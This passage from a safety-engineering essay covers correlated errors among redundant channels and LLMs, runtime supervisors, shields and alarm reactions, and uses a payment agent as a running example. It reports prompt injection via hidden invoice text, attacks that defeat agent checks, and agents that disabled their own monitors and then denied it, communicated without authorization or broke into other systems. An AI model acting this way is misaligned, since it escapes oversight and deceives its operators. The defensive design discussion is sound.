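Adding channels widens the gap between the error rate expected from independent channels and the actual rate. With five channels and a majority of three, independent errors of 5 percent would give a voting error of 0.12 percent. Because of the shared cause, the actual voting error is 1.06 percent, nine times as high, and adding more channels cannot bring it below 1 percent.

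### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s, the argument about independence was about N-version programming, a technique for ordinary software in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a vote. The case for very high reliability depended on the assumption that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference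 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. In one example, the program had to use the angle formed by three points to decide whether they lie on a straight line. The angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The shared faults Knight and Leveson had examined by then all involved programs from both universities, so having the same teacher can't explain them. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others, and different people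 made mistakes in the same places.

### The replies

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to develop N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their arguments in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought that the students' programming process was too casual and the testing too light, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own six-version experiment, which found one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance and another among the five that later tests uncovered.

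Knight and Leveson had better evidence than their critics on whether the programs failed independently. They replied that the critics had counted faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed together. Faults don't need to look alike to cause failures on the same input. A separate group led by NASA had also repeated the analysis on 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, and again rejected independence.

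Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. The critics' stronger objection was that only matching wrong outputs should count. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no result has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. Differing outputs are a useful warning on a railway, where the signals can turn red, but they are a failure in a system that has to keep working.

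In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote among three versions still reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. Their table of failures implies that three independent versions would have reached about 0.000001, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify the assumption that channels fail independently. To check that two channels fail together only once in a billion cases, a tester would have to run billions of cases.

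### The same test with coding agents

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million inputs.

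Over half of the programs never failed. The others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle contains them.

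Using different agents helped only a little. Both programs in a faulty pair failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) by the same agent and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) by different agents. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds.

### Measuring diversity

Two simple measures describe how differently a pair of channels behaves. Disagreement is the share of cases in which exactly one channel is right. Double fault is the share in which both are wrong. Suppose two networks classify 1,000 pictures as follows:

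| | Network B right | Network B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network A right | 920 | 30 |
| Network A wrong | 30 | 20 |

Each network is wrong on 50 of the 1,000 pictures. The disagreement rate is 60 / 1,000 = 6 percent, and the double fault rate is 20 / 1,000 = 2 percent. If their errors were independent, the double fault rate would be only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent.

Double fault matters more for safety, because high disagreement may only mean that one channel is bad. If a worse network replaced B and got 300 pictures wrong, including 30 of the 50 that A gets wrong, disagreement would rise to 29 percent and double fault to 3 percent.

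Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two causes of double faults:

double fault = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. In the example, 0.02 = 0.0025 + ρ × 0.0475, so ρ is about 0.37. Double fault cannot exceed the error rate of the better channel, and equals it when the other channel makes all the same mistakes.

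Doran and Reif's results for handwritten digits show how much neural networks can overlap. They compared fully connected networks, a simple type, with convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The two networks of the same type differed only in numerical precision.

| Pair of networks | Error of each alone | Both wrong, if independent | Same wrong answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
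| Two fully connected | 1.60%, 1.51% | 0.02% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| Fully connected and convolutional | 1.60%, 0.42% | 0.007% | 0.19% | 1.58% |
| Two convolutional | 0.42%, 0.49% | 0.002% | 0.21% | 0.46% |

The two fully connected networks shared about three quarters of their errors. For the better convolutional network, however, a partner of a different type was hardly more useful than one of the same type. Undetected errors fell to 0.19 percent with the different type and 0.21 percent with the same type. With the different type, the comparator also withheld more than three times as many answers, and the convolutional network had been right in most of those cases. These are small networks on an easy task, but the trade-off is general, since a weak partner's errors cause the comparator to withhold many correct answers.

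### Correlated errors between language models

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and they make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong options. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Using more accurate models makes each channel fail less often but may make the remaining failures more alike.

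The overlap in errors can be larger in specialized subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, yet a majority vote did worse than the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number that is easier to grasp. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

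n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. The correct labels came from a majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the result was almost the same on a different task, in which the models chose the better of two answers.

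Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated in a study by Gorbett and colleagues, but did not consistently reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. The study used 15 open models to judge whether claims were true and read their verdicts from their activations with linear probes. With one type of probe, these pairings reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

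This follows from the formula, since two models that each accept 20 percent of false claims would both accept 4 percent by chance alone. Diversity can't remove that overlap unless the models make opposite errors. The double fault of individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, a far larger spread than the difference between families. A developer should therefore measure the double fault of the actual pair on the actual task rather than assume that different brands make different mistakes.

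With three or more channels, measuring the errors each pair shares isn't enough to determine how often the combined system fails. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and each pair shares two errors. If all three share the same two errors, a majority vote fails on two questions. If each pair shares errors on a different two questions, the vote fails on six, but every question has at least one model that gets it right.

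Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no vote or selection among models' answers can succeed when every model is wrong. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 percent. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but it is very likely higher than predicted.

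### Redundancy for agents

An agent's developer can put the same question to different models or give the models different views of the same thing. One model might read the text stored in an invoice file while another reads a picture of the page. White text on a white background appears in the file but not in the picture, so an instruction hidden this way may affect only the model that reads the text. Two models that both read the stored text would share that weakness, even if different developers made them.

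Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of redundancy on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. One check compared the screenshot with the underlying structure of the web page. The other asked a separate model whether the proposed click fitted the screenshot and the instruction. Attackers could defeat both checks, and settings that caught more attacks also raised more false alarms. The agent's other protections already made it use 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and adding the separate model's check raised this to 6.6 times.

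Redundancy also can't correct information that is false at its source. Two models may both correctly read a fraudster's account number from an invoice. The supplier's record from earlier payments is a useful extra channel because the invoice can't change it.

### When agreement is evidence of correctness

In the example with 1,000 pictures, the two networks agree on at most 940, of which 20 are wrong. An agreed answer is therefore wrong about 2.1 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a single network. If the errors were independent, it would be wrong 0.3 percent of the time. Agreement is good evidence that an answer is right if both channels are usually right and seldom share an error. It is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. Two models that misread a ten-digit account number for unrelated reasons will almost never produce the same wrong number, whereas two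 wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

Even unanimous panels can be wrong. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

Asking one model many times is weaker still, because every attempt comes from the same training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed experiments in which models answered each difficult science question 50 times. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, at least 80 percent of the attempts agreed in about three quarters of the cases, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48 percent of the time. A smaller model from the same family, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28 percent of its high-agreement cases. Repeating a question reveals when a model is guessing, but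 not when it consistently makes the same mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A developer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the account number matches the supplier's record" and "the account number differs from the supplier's record". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. If both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the test.

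A monitor can also examine answers that two models agree on. Gorbett and colleagues trained one on the models' activations to detect claims that both had wrongly accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of claim it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets.

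## Supervision: keeping behaviour within safe limits

Redundant channels can agree on a wrong answer. A supervisor can still prevent harm, because it limits what the system does regardless of their answer.

The usual design pairs a complex component that proposes an action with a simpler, thoroughly verified one that permits, corrects or overrides it. The payment agent's spending cap permits or blocks a transfer. In the car, a filter might reduce the network's proposed acceleration, and an emergency controller might take over the brakes. Engineers call such designs safety cages, safety envelopes or runtime assurance.

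### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version for control systems is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It has two controllers, one advanced and one assured. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system in normal operation. The assured controller performs worse, but engineers have verified it. In a car, the assured controller might only be able to stay in the lane and brake to a stop. A monitor reads the state of the system many times a second and selects which controller's commands to let through.

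The switching rule depends on the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the assured controller could keep the system safe if it took over. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* points out that Simplex assumes engineers can determine this set at design time. A state can be safe for the moment without being recoverable. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from a stationary truck, hasn't hit anything, but it may already be too close to stop.

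At each check, the monitor therefore calculates the worst state the advanced controller could cause before the next check. If that state is recoverable, the advanced controller keeps control. Otherwise the assured controller takes over immediately, even if the advanced controller was about to brake. Engineers don't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe, because it loses control before its mistakes become irreversible.

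### A braking example

Suppose the assured controller brakes at a rate a of 6 m/s², and the brakes take effect after a delay t of 0.5 seconds. From speed v, the car needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 15 m/s, this is 15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres, so the supervisor must act while at least 26.25 metres remain. The table shows how the limit changes with speed and with the grip of the road.

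| Speed | Distance needed on a dry road (6 m/s²) | Distance needed on a wet road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.6 m | 6.7 m |
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 21.7 m |
| 15 m/s | 26.25 m | 45 m |
| 20 m/s | 43.3 m | 76.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 165 m |

The time between checks adds a little to this distance. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the network can accelerate the car at 3 m/s², the car could travel 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 m/s before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes 27.2 metres, so the monitor has to switch when about 28.7 metres remain.

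A wrong assumption about the road matters much more. If the supervisor uses the dry-road limit of 26.25 metres on a wet road, the car will still be moving at 10.6 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. The designer could always assume a wet road, but then the supervisor would intervene far more often than necessary in dry weather.

### What the designer has to prove

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, consider a company that adds AI to a system with a working conventional controller and keeps the old controller as the backup. The company has to support three claims: the monitor will hand over control before the system becomes unsafe, the old controller can keep the system safe from that point, and neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. A good operating record for the old controller supports the second claim but doesn't prove it, because the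 controller will now take over only when the system is already close to danger.

Whether the handover can happen in time depends on how fast the system changes. If a chemical tank takes ten minutes to overheat, the monitor can wait to see what the AI's commands do and then intervene. In a car, the monitor may have only a second or two. The payment agent's supervisor has to check every transfer before it goes through.

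Checking commands in advance can limit what the AI achieves. Winther and Fredriksen note that a monitor on the AI's output discards every command its rules reject, even one that is better than a conventional controller's. Monitoring the system's state gives the AI more freedom, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment, but this works only if the system changes slowly enough.

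### Shields

A shield applies the same idea to systems that act in separate steps, such as a robot moving between squares on a warehouse floor. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how a computer can build a shield from a model of the environment and a safety rule, such as "two robots should never collide", written in formal logic.

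The computer treats the problem as a game against the environment. It lists the states that break the rule, then adds every state from which the agent cannot guarantee avoiding the listed ones. It repeats the second step until the list stops growing. The shield then allows an action only if it cannot lead to a listed state.

Suppose a simplified car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and it then moves that number of squares. The car has speed 3 and five free squares ahead. If it keeps its speed, it uses three squares and has two left. It hasn't crashed yet, but it needs three more squares to stop, two for the next step and one for the step after, so it will hit the wall even if it brakes. The shield therefore blocks accelerating and keeping speed, which leaves only braking. With six free squares, it would also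 allow the car to keep its speed.

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Developers also use shields in training, because an agent that learns by trial and error would otherwise have to take many unsafe actions to learn that they are unsafe.

When an action's outcome is partly random, there may be no completely safe action. A probabilistic shield calculates how likely each action is to keep the system within the safety rule and blocks those whose probability is below a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues report that researchers wrote 43 safety rules for 31 Atari video games and built shields that checked a limited number of steps ahead. The resulting agents were the safest available for those games at the time.

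The main obstacle to building a shield in advance is the number of states, because the shield must determine which actions are safe in every state the system can reach. Ten features with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations. The shield can instead analyze only the next few steps while the system is running, but Könighofer and colleagues' method for this has no guaranteed limit on computing time. That may be acceptable for a payment agent, which can wait for the analysis to finish, but not for a moving car.

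### Control-barrier filters

A control-barrier filter works with continuous quantities, such as speed and distance. The designer defines a safety margin h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. When the AI component proposes a command u_AI, the filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe:

choose u to minimize (u − u_AI)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it can shrink. At zero it cannot shrink at all, so a system that starts inside the safe set stays there, provided the model of the system is right.

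For the car, suppose the brakes respond immediately. The margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, so h = d − v² / (2a). If u is the car's acceleration, the distance d changes at the rate −v and the speed v changes at the rate u, which gives dh/dt = −v − vu/a. The condition then becomes

u ≤ −a + aαh/v

With a = 6 m/s², v = 15 m/s and α = 1 per second, the highest acceleration allowed is −6 + 0.4h.

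| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 38.75 m | 20 m | 2 m/s² |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | 0 m/s² |
| 28.75 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 38.75 metres, the filter leaves it unchanged. At 28.75 metres, the filter changes the same output to braking at 2 m/s². If the network is already braking at 3 m/s² there, the filter does nothing. Simplex would let the network continue until the last moment and then brake hard, whereas the filter brakes earlier and more gently.

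Finding a suitable h is easy for one car and one fixed obstacle, but hard for complex systems. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that uses only affine functions, which are sums of the measured quantities with fixed weights plus a constant. These are easy to compute, but to be safe they must also rule out many harmless actions.

### Faults that a battery monitor cannot catch

A supervisor may cover only some of the dangerous faults. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* examines this problem for the AI estimator of battery charge described earlier, whose monitor relies on voltage and temperature. According to the study, developers can rely on such a monitor only if it can intervene in every failure mode of the AI component. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements stay with the AI component, and developers have to show that it meets them.

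The research team assigned each type of sensor failure to the monitor, the estimator or both. The estimator remained responsible for several, including readings that are off by a constant amount and readings that stick at a plausible value. If its estimate were 15 percentage points too low while the voltage and temperature were normal, the monitor would not intervene. The team paid particular attention to estimates that are too low because it associates them with the most severe hazard, the release of battery gas into the passenger compartment.

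They then tested how faulty sensor data affected the estimator, a neural network that read 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature. The team fixed a single bit in one of these inputs at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the new estimates with the originals. Faults in the voltage data caused the largest estimation errors, and faults in the temperature data caused the smallest. But when the bit was stuck at 0, the temperature data changed the most, so the size of a sensor error was a poor guide to its effect on the estimates.

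It was also hard to predict when errors would appear. One stuck bit in the voltage data had a significant effect only once the charge fell below about 44 percent, so a short test on a full battery would have missed it. The team concluded that the monitor needs to detect such faults, but left testing the monitor to future work. A monitor that reads the same faulty voltage signal could be wrong at the same time as the estimator.

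Aviation engineers face a similar condition. Civil aviation grades the rigour of software development from A, the strictest, to E. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023), if the monitor and backup have to meet level A, current practice requires that the AI function meet at least level C, that the monitor detect all the AI's failure conditions under all operating conditions, and that no failure of the AI can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think engineers can meet the last requirement by separating the components, but find it unclear whether they can meet the other two.

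Winther and Fredriksen are more optimistic, partly because their monitor's task is simpler. It has to detect that the system is approaching a dangerous state, whatever the cause, and can ignore AI errors that don't bring the system closer to one. This works if the dangerous state is measurable and develops slowly. It doesn't help with the low battery estimate if voltage and temperature give no warning.

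### Action rules for agents

The payment agent's supervisor can be a program that sits between the agent and the bank. The agent has no bank password and can only send requests to this program, which might apply the following rules:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read an invoice or a supplier's record | Allow |
| Pay an approved supplier up to 2,000 dollars at the usual account | Allow, up to 20,000 dollars a day in total |
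| Make a larger payment, or exceed the daily total | Hold for a clerk |
| Add a supplier or change an account number | Hold until a clerk has confirmed it with the supplier |
| Change these rules | Block |

The limit on the daily total is as important as the limit on each payment, because a compromised agent could otherwise drain the account in payments of 2,000 dollars. The daily limit means the agent can send at most 20,000 dollars a day without approval, however badly the model fails. The company can calculate this maximum without knowing anything about the model and decide whether it could afford the loss.

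The program has to check the transfer itself, not the agent's description of it. If a clerk approves a transfer of $8,000 to a particular account, the approval should cover only that amount and that account. Otherwise the agent could change the details afterwards, by mistake or because of a hidden instruction.

Designers can also narrow the task until simple rules are enough. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an automated shuttle bus that runs on its own isolated track, so it doesn't need sophisticated AI to detect other traffic. Similarly, a company can restrict the agent to suppliers it has already approved. The agent can then do less, but the program can enforce the restriction reliably.

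### How reliable is human approval?

People are unreliable supervisors of automated systems, so asking a person to approve doubtful actions is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Bloomfield and Rushby describe automation bias, in which people typically either ignore an automated system or trust it completely. A clerk who has just approved 300 correct payments will probably expect the next one to be correct too.

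People can also miss an error when the right information is in front of them. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the 1989 Kegworth air crash. A fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737 and smoke filled the cabin. On the earlier 737s that the pilots knew, the cabin's air supply came from the right engine, so they assumed that engine was at fault and shut it down. Several instruments correctly indicated the left engine, as did passengers and flight attendants, but the pilots kept to their first explanation. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died. OpenAI staff made a similar mistake in May 2026, when they noticed unauthorized communication between agents but underestimated it.

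These cases show how approval can fail, but not how often. The rate will depend on the task, so a company should measure its own by adding some invoices with known errors and counting how many the clerks miss.

Sending fewer requests for approval gives people more time for each one. If a clerk has to approve 400 payments a day and spends 30 seconds on each, the work takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the rules handle 380 of them, the clerk can spend ten minutes on each of the other 20 in the same time, but the rules have to pick out the 20 that most need review.

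The approval screen should also point out anything that contradicts the expected answer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an AI co-pilot should detect a pilot's mistaken picture of the situation and draw attention to the instruments that contradict it. For a payment, the screen could show that the account number differs from the one used for the supplier's last 12 invoices. This warning should be based on the company's own records, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

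### The supervisor needs its own view of the world

A supervisor with correct rules can still fail if its measurements are wrong. Suppose the car's supervisor uses the correct limit of 26.25 metres, but its distance readings are 20 percent too high. It will act when the true distance is only 21.9 metres, and the car will hit the obstacle at 7.2 m/s.

Some systems can be supervised without machine learning because conventional instruments can measure everything the supervisor needs. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted area. A conventional navigation system measures its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car is harder to supervise because the supervisor needs the locations of other road users, and the best systems for finding them use machine learning.

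A supervisor can sometimes manage with less information than the main system. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A supervisor that treats every solid object as an obstacle doesn't need to classify it, but it may also make the car brake hard for a cardboard box.

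Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a layer in between, as nuclear power stations do. A station's control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. In the car, a second AI system with its own perception could detect the unidentified box early and change lanes, so the emergency brake would seldom be needed. Only the emergency system would need the highest level of assurance.

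This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but the emergency system still has to detect the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. For hazards that the emergency system can't detect, safety still depends on the AI.

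### Some limits are hard to write down

Stopping distances and spending caps are easy to express as rules, but many dangerous situations aren't. A main lesson of *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* is that constraints covering all relevant hazards are difficult to write. The paper proposes two kinds of constraint. Internal constraints cover problems in the main driving system, such as a reported fault or a gap between the planned and actual paths. External constraints cover dangers in the traffic situation, such as following another car too closely, and may reveal an error that the internal ones missed.

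The same study suggests handling situations that nobody listed by estimating the risk over the next few seconds and intervening if it exceeds a threshold. This covers more cases, but the supervisor has to predict what other road users will do, which is one of the things that made the main system hard to verify.

Rules for agents can also miss cases that nobody foresaw. Few people would have thought to write "never cancel another person's booking" before an agent removed a stranger's gym reservation, though the rule looks obvious afterwards. A designer can instead list the allowed actions and block everything else. This works well for a payment agent, which needs only a few kinds of action, but a general assistant needs so many that the list would either leave out useful actions or allow harmful ones.

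### Keeping the supervisor out of reach

A supervisor also has to keep working when the component it supervises fails. Separate processors and power supplies help, but shared software can still make both fail together. Fenn and colleagues warn against sending the monitor any data that the AI function has already processed. If the car's network and its supervisor both use the same program to clean up laser readings, an error in that program can give both of them wrong data. Engineers would then have to develop the shared program as rigorously as the supervisor.

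An agent that can edit code or settings may change the supervisor directly. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. One agent had disabled alerts to the security team, and another had removed its monitor and then denied doing so. Both had treated routine coding instructions as permission. Telling an agent to leave its monitor alone is therefore not enough. The payment rules should run on a computer that the agent can't access, and any change to them should need a person's approval through a separate system.

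The system must also detect when the supervisor stops working. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* suggests that the car's supervisor send a regular signal to the main driving system, which brings the car to a safe state if the signal stops. An agent's developer shouldn't rely on the agent to respond in this way. Instead, the bank connection should refuse any payment without a fresh approval from the supervisor, so that payments stop if the supervisor is switched off.

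## Reaction: what the system does after an alarm

An alarm improves safety only if the system acts on it. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, most research on safety monitors focuses on detecting unsafe predictions. Designers therefore have less guidance on how the system should react. Choosing a reaction is difficult because each one depends on an assumption about the world that may be wrong.

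### From logging to stopping

The table lists the main reactions from mildest to strongest.

| Reaction | What it assumes | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm and carry on | Someone will read the log before any harm occurs | The system acts on the answer immediately |
| Retry | The cause is brief or random | The error repeats, or the first attempt already had an effect |
| Hold the last good value | The world changes slowly | Something moves fast, or the fault lasts |
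| Reject the answer | The system can manage without it | The system treats a missing answer as "nothing there" |
| Use a simpler method | The simpler method still works in these conditions | Both methods share a weakness |
| Reduce speed or permissions | Less speed or access means less harm | A slow car obstructs fast traffic, or a task is left half done |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is available, informed and quick enough | The person responds late, or many systems ask at once |
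| Stop | Standing still is safe | The car is on a railway crossing |

Retrying rarely helps with an image network because it usually gives the same answer to the same picture, so the system has to wait for a new picture. A language model can give a different answer each time, but repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to get past the monitor. If the model keeps getting a question wrong and the monitor misses 10 percent of wrong answers, the chance that at least one gets through in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, assuming the misses are independent. Retrying an action is riskier still. If a payment to a supplier went through but the bank's confirmation got lost, a second attempt pays the supplier twice.

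A system should hold the last good value only for a limited time. A car approaching a stationary truck at 15 m/s gets 7.5 metres closer in half a second, so a distance reading held for that long is 7.5 metres too large. The car can subtract the distance it has travelled, but that doesn't account for a pedestrian who changes direction.

Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed five software architects about how they handle model errors. Some systems fall back on a default output. A shop loses little by showing its bestsellers when its recommendation model fails, but a system that estimates the distance to a pedestrian has no harmless default. A recovery block instead passes the input to a second model when a check rejects the first model's answer, and then to a third if necessary. The backup might be less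 refined but better tested, though Myllyaho and colleagues warn that it may share the main model's defects or have even broader ones.

The right reaction also depends on what caused the alarm. A backup sensor can replace a failed camera, but when the network never learned to recognize a kind of object, Ferreira and colleagues advise against reactions that rely on a better estimate. For example, a car should slow down for an unknown object without trying to classify it.

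Slowing down is often the best choice when the cause of an alarm is unclear. In the braking example above, reducing the speed from 15 to 10 m/s cuts the stopping distance on a dry road from 26.25 to 13.3 metres. Similarly, the payment agent can be allowed to read invoices and prepare payments, but not send them.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

A train can usually stop when something goes wrong. Engineers call such a system fail-safe because a failure leads to a safe state. Two channels and a comparator are enough for such a system. One exception is a train on fire in a tunnel, which should usually keep going until it is outside.

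An aircraft in flight has no safe state within reach, so its essential functions must be fail-operational, meaning that they continue after a failure. This requires not just an alarm but another working channel that lasts until the aircraft lands. If a backup fails on average once in 10,000 hours and the nearest airport is three hours away, the chance that the backup fails on the way is about 3 in 10,000. For a car with the same equipment that needs ten seconds to reach the side of the road, the chance is about 3 in 10 million.

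Cars fall between these extremes. A car can stop, but it has to keep steering and braking until it reaches a suitable place. This driving is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and the state it ends in is called a minimal-risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that "minimal-risk condition" is a misleading name, because the industry definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

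### The time budget

A reaction works only if it takes effect before the fault can cause harm. ISO 26262 calls the available time the fault-tolerant time interval. Detection, the decision to react and the physical response must all fit within it.

Suppose a monitor checks the car's obstacle detector every 100 milliseconds, and the car brakes after three consecutive alarms. The brakes take another 200 milliseconds to respond. In the worst case, the fault begins just after a check, so the alarms come 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds later. The brakes then take effect after

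3 × 100 + 200 = 500 milliseconds

If the fault begins just before a check, the total is only 400 milliseconds, but the designer has to plan for the worst case.

This is the same delay as in the earlier braking example, so at 15 m/s on a dry road the car again needs 26.25 metres to stop. If the fault begins when a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, the car hits the pedestrian at 3.9 m/s. A car that brakes at the first alarm needs only 23.25 metres and stops in time.

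Waiting for three alarms in a row does filter out false ones. A monitor that checks ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm at one check in a thousand will do so about 36 times an hour. If these false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. Successive pictures look alike, so the real rate will be much higher, though still well below 36 an hour.

The rule can also delay the response to a real fault beyond 500 milliseconds, because the count starts again whenever the monitor misses a bad picture. If the monitor flags 80 percent of bad pictures, each independently of the others, it has only a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of flagging the first three in a row.

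Designers can reduce this trade-off by strengthening the reaction as evidence accumulates. The car might stop accelerating at the first alarm, brake gently at the second and brake hard at the third. A single false alarm then slows the car only a little, and if the danger is real, the car is already slowing when the second alarm comes.

### Hysteresis and the return to normal operation

Suppose the car slows down whenever a monitor's alarm score exceeds 0.8, and six successive scores are 0.79, 0.82, 0.78, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.83. With a single threshold, the car switches between normal and reduced speed five times. The repeated switching is uncomfortable and confuses other drivers, and each switch between controllers can introduce an error.

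Hysteresis prevents this by using a different threshold for the return. If the car resumes normal speed only when the score drops below 0.6, it slows down once and stays slow. A Simplex monitor needs a similar gap. If it returns control as soon as the system is barely recoverable, the advanced controller may push the system straight back to the limit.

A low score doesn't prove that the problem has gone, because the reaction may have hidden it. If motion blur caused the alarm, slowing the car sharpens the picture and lowers the score, but the blur returns when the car speeds up again. The conditions for resuming normal operation should therefore cover the cause as well as the alarm. A designer might require a low score for ten seconds, a successful self-test and, after a collision or a security breach, approval from a person.

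Operators can also resume work in stages. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused the runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then assessed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, but a significant number were still on hold in mid-August because they didn't meet the stricter requirements.

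### Cruise: the car that moved when it should have stayed put

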